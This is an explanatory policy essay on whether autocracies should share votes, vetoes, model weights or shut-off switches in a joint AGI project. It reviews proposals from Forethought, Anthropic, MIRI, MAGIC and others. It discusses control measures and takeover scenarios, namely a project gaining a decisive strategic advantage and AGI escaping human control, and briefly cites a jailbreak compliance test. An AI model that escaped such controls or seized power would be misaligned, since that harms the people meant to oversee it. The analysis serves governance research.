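# Giving authoritarian states shared control over a joint AGI project

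## What shared control of a joint AGI project means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do essentially all the economically useful work people do, at lower cost. Several researchers have proposed that governments should build it in one project that they fund and oversee jointly, instead of leaving it to private companies or a single state. About half the world's governments are autocracies, meaning states whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. The proposals differ on whether those governments should share control of the project, through votes, vetoes, staff posts, or keys to its models and data centres.

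No joint AGI project exists, only a handful of proposals, a few of them detailed. Officials and companies often use similar language but mean something else.

### The terms, and how far anyone has got

The definition of AGI as cheaper than human labour follows *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. This is a high bar, since the systems must cost less than people at every level of expertise. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* sets a lower bar, under which AGI need only match the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks, whatever it costs to run. A system might meet the lower bar some time before the higher one, so a treaty with clauses that take effect "when AGI arrives" would need to specify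 which definition applies.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the US government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The order's definition, reproduced in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers everything US law already calls artificial intelligence, so an American official who speaks of Super Intelligence may mean an ordinary chatbot.

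IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a plan to use "Super Intelligence" to speed up scientific discovery and give researchers more access to advanced computing. The countries are cooperating on using AI for science and have not undertaken to build AGI together, though the term "Super Intelligence" can make it sound as if they have.

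In October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had described three possible paths for AI at a staff meeting. One of them, nicknamed the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, would merge the leading laboratories into one organisation modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. In the version reported by The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, an international consortium would supply frontier models to participating nations. Altman reportedly preferred a different path, an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) adds that OpenAI means to choose between the paths within a year. OpenAI's *People must remain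 in control of the future* has since favoured competition, in an ecosystem where many developers succeed, and it treats superintelligence as still ahead.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, supports a "CERN for AI" but acknowledges that little groundwork has been done. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he gives the idea a low "policy readiness level" and thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and states. Forethought has gone into more detail than most, but its *International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of that work as closer to work in progress than to a finished publication.

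### Why control of the first AGI could matter so much

States already share control of satellites and particle accelerators without worrying much about how votes are divided. The reason to treat AGI differently is that, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the first project to build it could become a de facto world government.

Every AGI developer has to decide what its system will obey. Developers do this in a model specification, the written rules they train a model to follow, including whom it takes orders from and what it refuses to do. The obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the final say on what the specification means where it is unclear and on any changes to it. Under that arrangement, whoever controls the board directs the AGI and any later systems it helps build.

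An AGI could do AI research, which could produce better AI that would do the research faster still. This feedback loop is called an intelligence explosion. A large enough one would take the project from AGI to superintelligence before anyone else caught up, giving it a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate every other state. Forethought's examples include automating more than 99% of the economy, raising an army very quickly, disarming the other military powers without bloodshed, and stopping rivals from building their own superintelligence. The project could still choose to hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, but nobody outside could force it to.

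What shared control means depends on the size and shape of the jump in AI capabilities. According to Forethought, the properties that matter are how fast capabilities rise, how long the rise continues, and how far the project can manage without outside parties. If the project must keep buying chips or machinery from firms abroad, those firms can refuse to sell, however capable its models are.

Whether the jump will be that large is disputed, and Forethought doesn't claim to know. It considers an intelligence explosion "fairly likely", calls its own illustrations speculative, and says only that the evidence does not exclude the fast, long and concentrated version. Its list of things that might happen after AGI begins with "not much": bottlenecks slow progress, competitors catch up, and existing governments adapt without much trouble. The argument also assumes that engineers can make an AGI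 follow its specification. Given these uncertainties, the argument cannot yield a reliable probability, but it does suggest that founders would be unwise to wait until they know how large the jump is before settling who sits on the board. If no jump comes, a seat would still be worth having for the money and the military advantage, but it would not give its holder a share in governing the world.

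Some people who worry about concentrated power oppose a single project. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the present race to end in extinction or irreversible concentration of power. Its plan in *AI 2040* would let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Brundage, by contrast, wants one project far ahead of the rest, because a clear leader can slow down for safety without being overtaken by small rivals who skimp on it. Both have a point, because the lead that lets a project be careful would also make its board very powerful.

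The risk also depends on who owns the project. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling anyone, since its own government has far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over. A project run by one government has no higher authority over it, but other countries might restrain it by threatening war or withholding components that chip factories need until it gave them a copy of the model. Those threats work less well against a consortium, which would have more military strength, might include the entire chip supply chain, and would face fewer outside adversaries.

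A joint project weakens the checks that outsiders can apply and relies instead on the checks that members apply to one another. If those internal checks prove ineffective, the world could have more trouble restraining a joint project than a national one.

### The parts of control

Internal checks come in several forms, and a treaty could give a member some of them while withholding others.

| Part of control | What it lets a member do | What it leaves out |
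| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes | Help to pass decisions, or stop them where the member and its allies hold a blocking share (enough votes to stop a decision, though not enough to pass one) | Any effect when the others have the numbers |
| Veto | Stop a decision alone | The power to get anything done |
| Staff posts | Learn how the models work and, in some jobs, alter them | A formal say in policy |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Run the model without the project's permission, given enough computing power | A say in how the project trains the next model |
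| Shut-off switches | Halt the data centres | Any hold on copies that run elsewhere |
| A share of benefits | Receive profits, or access to the finished models | Any influence over decisions |

Although the bottom row isn't strictly a form of control, the table includes it because several proposals offer states benefits instead of a say in decisions.

Some parts are also harder for the other members to take back. They can remove a government's vote by treaty, but its engineers will still know what they learned, and a state that has copied the full weights will still have them after it is expelled from the project. Brundage wants the project to be very clear about who can know things and who can change a model's behaviour. He suggests testing a system in which staff see only segments of the technical secrets, to limit what one defector could reveal.

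Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" draft, which borrows from an international satellite consortium, shows that a country can have some parts of shared control without others. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and eight other founders, including the Netherlands, would hold 15% between them. The Netherlands would therefore lose any routine vote in which the United States opposed it. But its leaders would have access to the switches that turn off the data centres, and it would keep one piece of the encrypted weights, if engineers can make such a split work. A country outside the project that follows its rules would get a share of the profits and paid access to some models, but no influence over decisions.

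Whether to include China is therefore several questions. A government might reasonably trust Beijing with an off switch but not the model weights, or give it a share of the profits but neither of the other two.

### Which states count as autocracies

Proposals that would restrict control to democracies need some way of telling which states those are. One yardstick is the Regimes of the World measure, which sorts countries into four categories. It uses data from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project with its institute at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. The latest figures, for the end of 2025, come from Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*. (This Altman is David Altman, a political scientist.)

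| Category | Test | Countries, end of 2025 | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | China, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections take place, but they are not free and fair enough, or freedom of expression and association falls short | 57 | Russia, India, Hungary |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory suffrage and freedoms | 56 | United States, United Kingdom, Brazil |
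| Liberal democracy | All of that, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties, and equality before the law | 31 | Japan, Germany, South Korea |

That makes 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, compared with 91 and 88 a year earlier, according to the advocacy group Democracy Without Borders. Although the counts are close, 74% of people live in autocracies.

Besides China and Russia, the list includes countries that readers may not expect, such as India, Mexico, Singapore, Ukraine and Hungary, which is a member of the European Union. A rule that barred every autocracy by this measure would bar all of them. The total of 92 is only an approximate count of potential members, because V-Dem rates Hong Kong, Gaza, the West Bank, Somaliland and Zanzibar separately.

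Many states are close to the line between democracy and autocracy. Because the ratings carry measurement error, the classification of 21 countries is uncertain. Thirteen of the democracies might be autocracies, including Kenya, Nigeria and Malaysia, and 8 of the autocracies might be democracies, including Mexico and Indonesia. Allowing for this error, Nord and colleagues put the number of democracies between 74 and 95 and the number of autocracies between 84 and 105. A treaty that based a country's vote on its category alone would sometimes be basing it on measurement error.

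Countries also become more or less democratic over time. Nord and colleagues find 44 countries becoming more autocratic and only 18 becoming more democratic. In 2025 the United States ceased to be classed as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years, mainly because power had shifted from Congress to the president. It still counts as a democracy because its elections held up. The United Kingdom and Canada now rank as electoral democracies too, though the data would allow all three to be classed as liberal democracies. Brazil and Poland have both recently reversed a decline. A project to build AGI might run for many years, and some of its founders could plausibly change category in that time, so choosing only democracies at the start doesn't guarantee a board of democracies later.

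### What is in dispute

Forethought argues that several governments should be on the board because if one turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. It is unclear whether a government that is already authoritarian can provide that check. Its vote might disperse power by stopping the United States or anyone else from taking over the project, or it might give one more ruler influence over the model specification.

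People also disagree about what membership would do inside the autocracy. It could give a repressive government money, models and trained staff that strengthen it at home, even if that government's vote made the project safer for everyone abroad. The domestic and international effects are therefore separate questions.

A state that the founders leave out might respond by accepting a share of the benefits and following the rules, or it might join a rival bloc, perhaps around the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organization. Forethought fears that it might steal the weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project's facilities, but is still reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power.

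## The case for keeping control among democracies

Much of the reasoning behind Forethought's reluctance comes from the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), they consider how the founders of the first AGI project should design it in case it ends up ruling the world. They think it would then be extremely important to keep the project from becoming an autocracy. Keeping the AI under control also matters, but they expect the project's design to affect this less. They hold these views weakly and don't claim that a coalition of democracies is the best arrangement overall.

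One practical reason they give is that a project in which the whole world had a democratic say would require the United States to give up a great deal of power. Pushing hard for such a project might lead Washington to build AGI alone, which they consider more likely to end in something like autocracy. This is a good argument against a worldwide body, but it applies less to admitting one or two autocracies to a project that Washington still leads.

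The other reasons concern what democracies are like. In Forethought's draft plan for a project, MacAskill writes that democratic governance is "more likely to lead to extensive moral reflection, compromise and trade". Trade here means bargains between people with different values. For instance, people who care most about animals might give up a claim to some future resource in return for an end to factory farming.

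MacAskill states this as a belief and gives no evidence for it. It is plausible, since elected leaders have to defend their views in public and can lose office to people who disagree with them. But these leaders answer to their own voters, and a joint AGI project would mostly affect people outside its member countries, who can't vote them out.

### How many leaders would have to agree

MacAskill thinks few leaders of democracies want to rule as dictators, so the median leader in a coalition is much less likely to want this than a single leader picked at random. He also expects each member to fear losing power to the others and therefore to insist on checks and balances when the founders write the rules.

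Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* includes a simple model of how sharing control among democracies could reduce the risk of autocracy. It assumes that the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses at any one time. A project under one leader then has a 20% chance of a leader who tries to make it autocratic. If *n* countries would have to work together to do this, the chance falls to 0.2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 0.16% for four countries.

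The 20% is an illustrative assumption. The formula also assumes that four particular countries must all agree, and that each leader's chance of turning is independent of the others'. The table keeps the 20% and changes these other two assumptions.

| Who would have to want an autocratic project | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| One particular leader | 20% |
| Four particular leaders | 0.16% |
| Any four of nine leaders | 8.6% |
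| Any six of nine leaders | 0.3% |
| Four particular leaders, when authoritarian politics can spread between countries | 4% |

The last row assumes a one-in-ten chance of an authoritarian wave that raises each leader's risk to 80%. Without a wave, each leader's risk is about 13%, so the average is still 20%. These numbers are invented too, but with them even an unlikely wave makes the joint risk about 26 times as high. A commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, raised this problem in a reply to MacAskill and Hadshar, arguing that designers should worry most about failures that strike several countries at once. Nord and colleagues found 44 countries becoming more autocratic, which suggests that the worry is realistic.

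The model may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes every would-be autocrat is willing to help the others, when each might want the project for himself.

The voting rules determine which row applies. MacAskill's draft treaty would require two-thirds (six) of its nine founders to agree to major decisions, such as changing the model specification. On this model, that rule gives good protection. The top row applies to routine decisions, because the United States could pass them alone.

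On the same assumption, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the nine leaders has authoritarian impulses at any given time, so founders should expect to have such a leader among them. If that leader governs New Zealand, the case for a coalition can still hold, because the other members could outvote it. If that leader governs the United States, the other members would have to rely on the founders' majority for major decisions, and on the shut-off switches and split model weights that MacAskill proposes for this danger.

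Another commenter, damc4, objected that no elected government has faced a situation where the people in office could seize so much power so quickly. This seems right, and it weakens any estimate based on how leaders behave now. A leader who shows no interest in personal rule while courts and elections prevent it might want it if AGI made it easy.

### Counting the people represented

MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that a large coalition achieves most of the possible gain in representation, counted in tenfold increases. Going from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people is eight tenfold increases. Going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion people adds only about one more. The nine founders in MacAskill's draft have roughly 750 million inhabitants in total, so the arithmetic holds for them.

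They hope this count captures the diversity of moral views. They want many views in the project because a wide mix makes it more likely that at least some parties are thoughtful, and because people with different values can then compromise. They add that even a worldwide democracy would leave out most of the beings who matter morally, such as future people, animals and digital minds.

But government delegates would run the project, not citizens, and counting governments gives a different answer. Going from one government to nine is a gain of about one order of magnitude, while going from nine to all 193 members of the United Nations gains about 1.3. By that count, opening the project to every member would achieve more than forming the coalition did. Neither count measures control properly. Counting governments ignores that a delegate who answers to an elected government has some reason to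 care what voters think, while counting citizens wrongly implies that eight hundred million people would each have direct control over the model specification.

Population size is also a poor measure of diversity. The founders are all rich countries, and several have close historical ties, so another hundred million people from them might add few new moral views, and the same number from Indonesia or Nigeria might add more.

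Supporters of a democratic coalition have a good reply to anyone who wants to admit China so that its 1.4 billion people are represented. China's delegate would answer to the leaders of the Communist Party, whom those people can't vote out, so the seat would represent only a few more people. The reply is weaker against someone who wants a diversity of views, because those leaders might hold views that nobody else on the board holds.

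### What the survey asked

Finally, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that giving the whole world a democratic say might increase the risk of authoritarianism. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good for their country. The figure was 31% among the countries most likely to join a multilateral project, which are the founders in MacAskill's draft except New Zealand.

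The countries and the question match a survey that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, carried out in early 2023. According to Pew's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?*, interviewers asked about rule by a strong leader who can make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts, and about rule by the military. Pew counted everyone who called at least one of these systems a good way to govern their own country.

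Pew's headline figure for the 24 countries is 31%, less than half of Forethought's, probably because Pew took the median country, so India (85%) and Sweden (8%) counted equally. A rough calculation that weights each country by population gives about 63%, close to Forethought's number, and about 32% for the likely members. India raises the weighted figure considerably because about two-fifths of the people in the surveyed countries live there. Without India, it falls to around half. Other countries also contribute to the gap with the likely members. Balachandran's *85% of Indians surveyed by Pew Research Centre backed authoritarianism* reports 71% for Mexico, 67% for Kenya and 66% for South Africa, against 32% for the United States.

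Weighting by population makes sense if the alternative is a world body in which every person has an equal vote, which is what MacAskill and Hadshar have in mind. Giving seats to autocratic governments is a different alternative, and the survey provides little evidence about it. Pew did not interview anyone in China, Russia or Saudi Arabia.

Nor does the poll seem a good guide to how governments behave. Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal*, give separate figures for the strong leader, and some of them are awkward for the argument:

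| Country | Share calling rule by a strong leader good, 2023 | V-Dem category, end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | 35% | Liberal democracy |
| Japan | 33% | Liberal democracy |
| United Kingdom | 31% | Electoral democracy |
| United States | 26% | Electoral democracy |
| Germany | 16% | Liberal democracy |
| Hungary | 15% | Electoral autocracy |

Support for a strong leader in Hungary had fallen from 24% in 2017, yet V-Dem still classed the country as an autocracy. Japan and South Korea, both founders in MacAskill's draft, had more than twice Hungary's level of support. Across all 24 countries, however, Wike and colleagues find that support is generally lower in places that V-Dem and similar projects rate as more democratic, which favours Forethought's position. Support is also lower in richer countries, with a correlation of −0.80 with income per person. The answers are therefore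 some evidence of a country's politics, but not enough to predict how its delegate would vote.

People's answers also change with who is in power. Good Authority's *More Republicans now support "strong leaders" who "bend the rules"* (2026) reports that by 2023, with a Democrat in the White House, more Democrats than Republicans in an American survey approved of leaders who bend the rules to get things done. Republican support then increased under Trump. Some people who favour a strong leader may just be thinking of the current one.

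Many people who like the idea of a strong leader also like elections. In all 24 countries Pew surveyed, solid majorities said representative democracy is a good way to govern. When interviewers asked what would improve their country's democracy, hardly anyone proposed replacing it, and the share reached 1% only in Greece, Israel and Spain.

In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli report a survey experiment with more than 42,000 people in 17 countries. International majorities rejected a world government only when the researchers left its form unspecified and gave each country equal weight. In *New Oxford/Dublin research*, published on EJIL: Talk!, they report that overwhelming majorities in countries across the global North and South support a democratic world government that deals with problems such as climate change. They did not ask about AGI,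 but their questions are more relevant than Pew's, and the results give little reason to think that the world's voters would choose a strongman to run a global institution.

### The nine founders

MacAskill's draft treaty, "Intelsat for AGI", names nine founding countries for the project. Five make up the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry.

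All nine are democracies, but MacAskill chose them for other reasons. The Five Eyes already have arrangements for sharing secrets, and the chip suppliers have something an AGI project can't do without. Taiwan, home of the leading chipmaker TSMC, is also a democracy and would qualify as a chip supplier. He leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, although it could apply later as "Chinese Taipei".

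He would invite China as a non-founding member, because he presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. Any government could join by buying shares and accepting the rules, and a country that supplied more than 1% of the investment would get a seat on the board. As a member, China would receive profits, the right to buy advanced chips, and votes in proportion to its shares. In return, it would have to seek permission for any training run above 10²⁷ floating-point operations (a measure of total computation) and let inspectors verify that the resulting model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

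The draft comes from someone who wants democracies in charge, yet it would let the largest autocracy buy some votes. It reserves for the founders the power to stop the other members from taking over. The autocracy would not get the founders' shut-off switches or a piece of the encrypted weights, and it would have no part in the separate founders' majority that major decisions require. Rejecting a willing applicant is one of those major decisions, so the founders and other voting members could also refuse to admit it.

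MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control over AGI. He thinks a coalition of democracies would make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries than a project led by the United Nations, and would be less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council. But he also thinks it would be less legitimate and less likely to include China, and leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict.

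The arrangement would also be temporary. The members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A country that disliked the temporary terms could hope for better ones then, but the founders might already have AGI, and they would have much less need to offer that country anything.

### Amodei's coalition

Others who want democracies to stay ahead don't propose a joint project. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues urged the United States to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. The Hoover Institution, which published the report, describes three circles of cooperation, one for the core partners in defence, one for countries that produce AI, and one for everyone else worried about the risks. Under such a plan, Washington could discuss safety with a rival producer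 without letting it into the defence circle.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He suggests that a government with a hundred million such geniuses could assign ten million to military strategy and another ten million to making drones. An army facing an opponent whose AI was three years ahead might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent, so he considers it very important that the most powerful countries are democracies, or at least have strong protections against AI-driven repression.

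He therefore wants democracies to form a coalition of sovereign states. Members would share chips and the machines that make them, and work together to deny both to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, share intelligence and defend one another against hostile AI. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would have no common board or shared model to control.

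Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States, including a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and limits on the personal data the state can buy in bulk and analyse. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and gradually admit other countries prepared to meet its standards, ideally until it included the whole world. An autocracy could in principle qualify by changing how it uses AI, without holding free elections. Amodei hopes that access to chips and other benefits would make this change worthwhile, and that staying outside would become steadily less attractive.

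Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the bad one, Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead of China's.

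Anthropic gives two reasons for wanting a bigger lead over China that also bear on who should control AGI. The first is that dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everybody else, and AI could do that work without them. The second is that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly. Anthropic points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. These results show that Chinese developers took less care at the time, but not that autocracy was the cause, since younger companies with less money and computing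 power might take as little care under any government.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this argument. It asks Washington to tighten controls on chips for China, punish Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and promote American AI abroad. Each measure would hurt Anthropic's competitors or help it find customers. That is a reason to check its claims against other sources, particularly its claim that Chinese laboratories keep up largely by evading chip controls and copying American models. The argument could still be right, and Amodei also supports measures that would cost his company money, including compulsory outside testing and a government power to block the release of dangerous models.

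For anyone who mainly fears domination by a single state, the larger problem is that "democracies" here mostly means the United States. In the good future Anthropic describes, every frontier laboratory is American. Amodei accepts that democratic governments and companies could both misuse AI to seize power, and he wants laws to restrain them. But if an American president ignored those laws, the other members would have no votes on the models and no switches to turn them off. The Netherlands and Japan could stop supplying chipmaking equipment, but that would only slow the production of new chips and wouldn't affect the models already running.

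## The case for giving autocracies a share of control

Most people who want autocracies inside an AGI project are thinking of China, the autocracy most likely to build AGI by itself. They have four main reasons. Limits on AI won't hold if a state that could break them stays outside. Governments that distrust each other will watch each other closely. A project that leaves out most of humanity lacks legitimacy. And a state with a stake in the project has less reason to steal from it, sabotage it or race against it.

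These reasons don't all support the same arrangement. Some would justify a veto for China but nothing for Vietnam, and others would justify a share of the profits but no votes. Some people who give these reasons don't want anyone to build AGI soon, whether or not China takes part.

### One project and a ban on the rest

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) set out an early plan for an inclusive project. MAGIC would be the world's only legal developer of advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a thousandth of the amount at which MacAskill's draft treaty would require permission. Cloud-computing companies would block larger runs. Members would also refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to states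 that stayed out or broke the rules.

The United States and China might launch the project with a first group of supporters, but they would have to promise early on that any country could join, because the ban works better the more countries enforce it. Members would receive scientific results, such as new medicines, and later a share of the profits from general-purpose systems if those proved safe. Countries now outside the race would also gain some influence over how AI develops.

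Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that including everyone may conflict with security. They propose that many countries take part in the ban but few in the most advanced research. The project would choose scientists based on their expertise, conflicts of interest and security checks, while trying to represent many countries. The scientists would work in a facility cut off from the internet, and each would see only part of the research. They would face prison for breaking their confidentiality agreements, and would promise not to work on similar projects afterwards. The facility would be in a neutral country like Singapore, which is an autocracy on V-Dem's measure.

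The confidentiality agreements would probably be least effective at stopping scientists from taking secrets home to governments that want them, because those governments would have little reason to send the scientists to prison.

It is also unclear how much control an ordinary member would have. The paper doesn't explain how governments would vote, who would choose the scientists or who would hold the model weights. A country could belong to MAGIC without having any scientists there. Hausenloy and colleagues think the economic benefits and greater safety would still attract such a country. They may be right, but most members would then be rewarded for following the rules while having very little control. The paper also leaves aside whether governments would ever agree to the ban.

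### Why China would have to be inside

The need for China's participation is clearest in a plan to build no AGI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would stop everyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which might take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to end in disaster if anyone builds it with present methods.

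They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. A halt would therefore have to cover every country, and they think only the United States and China together have enough influence to achieve that.

The treaty would give the United States and China equal power. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would set policy and the budget, and appoint the head of a technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. The Council could act only if both governments agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Council could admit more members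 later, or invite other countries to join its debates without a vote.

This treaty would halt development, so China would get no AGI to run and no part in designing one. The draft therefore supports the claim that restraint won't work without China, but not the claim that China should help control an AGI. Scher and colleagues mention a joint global project as an alternative but reject it for now, because nobody, including an international body, knows how to give a superintelligence human values. They suggest that a globally monitored project could be one of the conditions for lifting the limits. Since both governments would have to approve higher limits, China could presumably demand a share of control in return for its approval.

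Including China would disadvantage Taiwan, whose chip factories the treaty would have to cover. Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

They also answer the objection that their plan would help authoritarian governments, which could abuse new powers to track chips and researchers. They think the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral controls as safeguards. These would probably restrain a government with independent courts better than one without them, so the reply is more convincing for the United States than for China.

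### Autocracies that could not build AGI

The need for restraint justifies a seat for very few countries. Vietnam, for example, won't build AGI first if the others pause. The founders need Vietnam to keep illegal data centres off its territory and not pass on chips, and they can ask for both without giving it a vote. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow once the United States and China agree, some in return for security guarantees or access to AI infrastructure, and reluctant ones under pressure from economic sanctions.

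More countries might qualify later. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power for a frontier model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, which is under the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms partly to prevent this. If that failed, more states could break out, and more would have a claim to a veto. But they want to keep the Council small, because each extra member whose consent it needs slows its response.

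Russia is a harder case. Even without building AGI, it could threaten the project's data centres with missiles. Scher and colleagues recognise that the permanent members of the UN Security Council will join only if it suits their interests, and Russia might want more than money. But if the founders give control to states because those states could do damage, other governments will have a reason to acquire the same ability.

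### Calling off the race

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the closer China gets to the United States in AI, the less sense it makes for the United States to race. They wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched some of the best American ones. Many Americans took the release as a reason to go faster.

Some proponents of shared control compare the race to build AGI to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, might reasonably run. If both runners start together and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

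Suppose a country has a probability *p* of winning the race, and it values winning at *W*, losing at −*L*, and a truce at zero. Racing is better than a truce only if *pW* > (1 − *p*)*L*. If losing is four times as bad as winning is good, the country should race only when its chance of winning is above 80%.

The same reasoning can support Anthropic's position. A country with the long lead Anthropic wants for the United States is more like the runner near the finish. The two sides could therefore accept the same logic and disagree only about how close China is, or could get. Goldstein and Salib themselves doubted in March 2025 that China had caught up, and Anthropic still saw an American lead in May 2026. Neither position is much help in estimating *p* without an estimate of how long the race will last.

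Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that each step ahead in AI may be worth more than the one before. They answer that when two countries are level, the first few steps gain little and the rival can match them. This seems right if each country can see what the other is spending. But a government that expected to pull ahead unnoticed would still have a reason to try.

Goldstein and Salib's alternative is a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive. The two governments would have equal control and take equal shares of the profits as tax revenue. Both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would be tempted to start a war before the other pulled ahead. Each would still worry that the other was racing in secret, but Goldstein and Salib think limited transparency could be enough. The two governments would need to be confident that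 nobody had a better model than the joint laboratory, which wouldn't require inspecting every model. Goldstein and Salib also expect the best models to need data centres too large to hide. They cite New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, as a precedent for this transparency, but admit that its checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

All of this assumes that the rivals are nearly equal, so it applies to China and not to weaker autocracies. It also doesn't explain why a rival would need control and not just a share of the benefits. The best answer is probably that the other members could break their promises of money and access once they had AGI, because they might no longer need China's cooperation. A veto or a shut-off switch would give China some protection against that.

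A member can also steal more easily than an outsider, because its engineers could take what they learn to a secret national programme of its own. How much a share of control increases the risk of theft depends on what the member gets. A shut-off switch reassures the member and gives it very little to copy, but a member with a full set of the model weights would have no need to steal them.

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024), a physicist at MIT, criticizes the democratic coalition for a different reason. He objects to the "entente", Amodei's version of the coalition from that year, in which democracies would scale up AI quickly. Tegmark argues that this would almost certainly make China race too, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety. He calls the result a suicide race because engineers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the race would end in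 disaster for the winner too.

Tegmark doesn't want a joint project either. He wants each country to forbid AGI until its developers can give numerical safety guarantees, as jet engine makers do, while still allowing AI tools that people can control. He expects the United States and China to do this out of self-interest once they understand the danger, and then press other countries to follow. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful about countries acting separately, since a country that stops alone gets overtaken.

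If Tegmark is right that nobody can control AGI, a jointly run laboratory would be as dangerous as a national one, and a seat on its board would be worthless. If he is wrong, his case against the coalition is much weaker, and who gives the AGI its orders matters again. A commenter on his post suggested that the real disagreement is over whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism. This seems to explain much of the dispute about China. Someone who mainly fears uncontrolled AI could accept a Chinese veto in exchange for slower development, while someone who mainly fears permanent dictatorship would consider the veto far too great a concession.

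### Suspicion as a check

Forethought wants several governments on the board so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. But if they are all allies, the same political shift could affect several of them at once, and they may not check up on one another. China's rivalry with the United States would provide a check that doesn't depend on either government's good character. An American president who tried to take over the project would threaten China's security, so Beijing would have a strong reason to stop him, whatever it thought of democracy.

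Scher and colleagues build some of this into their treaty. They expect the United States and China to assume that each other is hiding chips, so each country would do its own checking as well as hold a veto.

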